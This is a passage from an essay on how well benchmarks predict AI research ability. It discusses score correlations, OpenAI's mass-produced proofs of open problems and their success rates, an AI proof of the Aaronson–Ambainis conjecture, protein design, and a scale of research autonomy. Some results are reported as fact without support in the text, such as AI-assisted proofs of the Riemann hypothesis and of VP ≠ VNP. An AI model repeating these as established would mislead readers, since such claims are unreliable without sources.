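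| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | not given | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72%, or 41% after conversion |

A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ilić and Gignac called the common factor in models' scores "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

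Much of this pattern may come from comparing models of very different sizes. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both grow with age, but hardly at all among adults. Samples that range from tiny to huge models will similarly produce a strong general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It would probably be lower still among the ten best models, which people compare when they ask whether AI can do science.

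A claim to have measured a distinct scientific intelligence therefore requires science scores to correlate more closely with each other than with scores in law or programming. If they correlate just as closely with scores in those fields, a science benchmark measures general ability through scientific content. Such a benchmark would still be useful for choosing a model, but the name "scientific general intelligence" would overstate what it measures.

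Across the six leading models from December 2025, SGI-Bench scores for laboratory protocols and research ideas have a correlation of almost exactly −1. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest for ideas and by far the lowest for protocols. Selection explains some of this, because models with nearly equal totals must be weaker on one task if they are stronger on another. Differences in scoring rules may explain more of it. But a single underlying ability would not by itself produce this pattern.

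### The record in mathematics

Open problems avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, because they have no answer key to leak and no examiner has arranged the steps in advance. OpenAI now uses such problems as tests. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, mentions that the company found its disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May while evaluating an unreleased model.

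The August announcement presented ten selected results. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in ten had succeeded, the cost per result, including failed attempts, would have been closer to $20,000.

OpenAI did give a denominator for its next release. It had posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, and on 6 October it posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the total down, which gives these approximate figures:

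| Outcome | Problems | Share of all attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | 234 | 6% |
| Complete computer-checked proof at release | 156 | 4% |

A score of 9% is extraordinary on a list of open problems. Such a list is difficulty filtering applied to people, since it leaves out everything mathematicians have solved, so human experts score zero by construction. The rate also depends on the list. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems on FrontierMath Erdős. The internal model did not solve only obscure problems, since its proofs include 90 of the problems on an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important in mathematics.

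People at OpenAI chose the problems, nearly all of which mathematicians had posed. The model did most of the work alone. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. One of the biggest results did not come from the standard procedure. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out.

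OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. This matters because a prompt can contain a good idea as well as a question, and LabBench gives reason to doubt that such hints are harmless.

The checking was partly automatic. Lean verifies every step from the definitions to the conclusion, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. This is much easier than checking the proof. The statement of the zeta result takes nine lines, while the paper is 199 pages long.

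Some of the other papers contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and that two further papers depended on it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

The proofs took longer to understand than to check. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that hardly anyone had yet understood any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found that the model's proof of it often cited irrelevant work and was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. Finding a proof and explaining it are evidently separate skills, much as prediction and explanation were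 on EurekaBench.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A month later an AI system settled a question from 2009. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. Known quantum algorithms with dramatic speedups rely instead on a hidden pattern in their input.

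The conjecture turns this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies at all, some bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, work out the simpler polynomial that remains, and repeat until the value hardly varies. For most inputs, this gives a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer, and the number of bits read grows only as a fixed power of T.

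*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, reports that the company's staff gave the problem to their own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed verification in Lean. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Four experts, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof and wrote an exposition of it.

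The system's success rate is unknown because the company did not publish a list of problems that its system failed to solve. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much the company's software contributed and how much the model did. The proof also builds on earlier ideas from several mathematicians, as most human proofs do. Aaronson had been surprised not to find the conjecture in OpenAI's October release, since he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If OpenAI did try it and fail, that failure was a poor guide to what another system could do a few weeks later.

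### Proteins in the laboratory

The best comparable case from laboratory science is less autonomous. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had reasoned and written code to design new proteins that bind to given target molecules. Designing such proteins is an early step towards many drugs. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*.

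People set the goal here, and specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The check was a physical experiment, which a language model cannot perform by itself. Still, an 11% success rate is practical, because if each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked.

### Degrees of autonomy

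The cases differ in who chose the problem and who did the work, and these two questions give a simple scale:

| Degree | Who chooses the problem | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | people | a person and a model together | the Riemann hypothesis |
| Partly delegated | people | AI does much of the thinking, people or other systems do the rest | protein design |
| Delegated | people | AI, from the prompt to a finished result | most of OpenAI's October proofs; the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
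| Self-directed | AI | AI | none of these cases |

The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, is in the first row, where the AI has the least autonomy. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. A result's importance is therefore a poor guide to the AI's autonomy, which is why King reports the two separately. On his scale, delegated research is close to level 3.

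How the result was checked should be reported separately from this scale, because scientists also rely on others to check their work and nobody considers them less independent for it. Checking still matters because it determines how much a reader can trust a result that no person has understood.

It is debatable how much weight problem choice deserves. Doctoral students often get their problems from supervisors and still do research, but preparing good problems takes work. Quanta Magazine describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom built the online list of Erdős's problems that AI systems now attempt, which had nearly 1,000 entries by August 2025. Where Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version. He also had to find out which problems were really open, since some had been solved years earlier. A system that starts from such a list benefits from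 this work.

### What the scores did and did not predict

Models with high scores have still depended a good deal on people. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval's problems, yet it misread bacterial plates, and its choice of what to do next usually differed from that of experienced laboratories. Song and colleagues had made the general point in 2025 by comparing exam questions to coursework, where straight A's do not make someone a great researcher.

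Low scores were also a poor guide to what AI could not do. In December 2025 the best model scored 33.83 on SGI-Bench. Within a year, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and several other famous statements. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists two more results from November. One is that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The other is that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had expected proving any value above 2 to be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

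The obvious explanation is that the models improved. Those available in December 2025 did not prove these theorems, so their low scores on SGI-Bench may have been fair at the time, but it would have been a mistake to treat those scores as a forecast. SGI-Bench, though broad, also had no tasks that required new proofs. FrontierMath, a narrower test on which the best score rose quickly to about 41% during 2025, was a better early sign.

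A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds on typical tasks, whereas a model needs to succeed only once to make a discovery. If a model had a 1% chance of proving a major theorem on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 99% chance of at least one proof in 500 attempts, but it would score 1% on a test made of such theorems. Something similar may explain why models in SDE found excellent candidates even in projects where they scored low on the related questions.

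### Why mathematics may be a special case

Making many attempts is useful only if someone can tell which ones worked. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs with little effort and almost no errors, so a system that fails 90% of the time can still produce a record of only correct proofs.

Experiments give less certain answers. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a laboratory tests them all. If the tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, the laboratory will report 80 true results and 45 false ones. More than a third of the apparent discoveries would be wrong, although the AI's hypotheses were right as often as the proofs in the mathematical case. Repeating the experiments would remove most of the false results but would take more time and materials.

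Laboratory work would also be far slower. A model can abandon a failed proof after three hours and lose only computing time, but growing cells or ageing a battery can't be rushed. Attempting 4,000 open problems in biology, with a real experiment for each, would be a very large research programme. Even Autonomous Science Bench involves no new measurements.

A mathematical problem also comes with everything needed to solve it, apart from ideas and known theorems. In a laboratory, some of the relevant information is in a blurred band on a gel or a technician's memory of what went wrong last time. The agents' weaknesses with raw data and missing controls would do much more damage in a laboratory than in a proof, where Lean rejects any step that does not follow.

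These differences are matters of degree. Theoretical physics and computer science are close to mathematics, and OpenAI's October release included computer science problems. Some laboratory questions, such as whether a protein binds, also have fairly quick and clear answers, which is probably part of why protein design is among the first successes. A study of whether a drug slows dementia has to follow patients for years, so an AI that proposed such drugs would get very few chances to learn from its mistakes.
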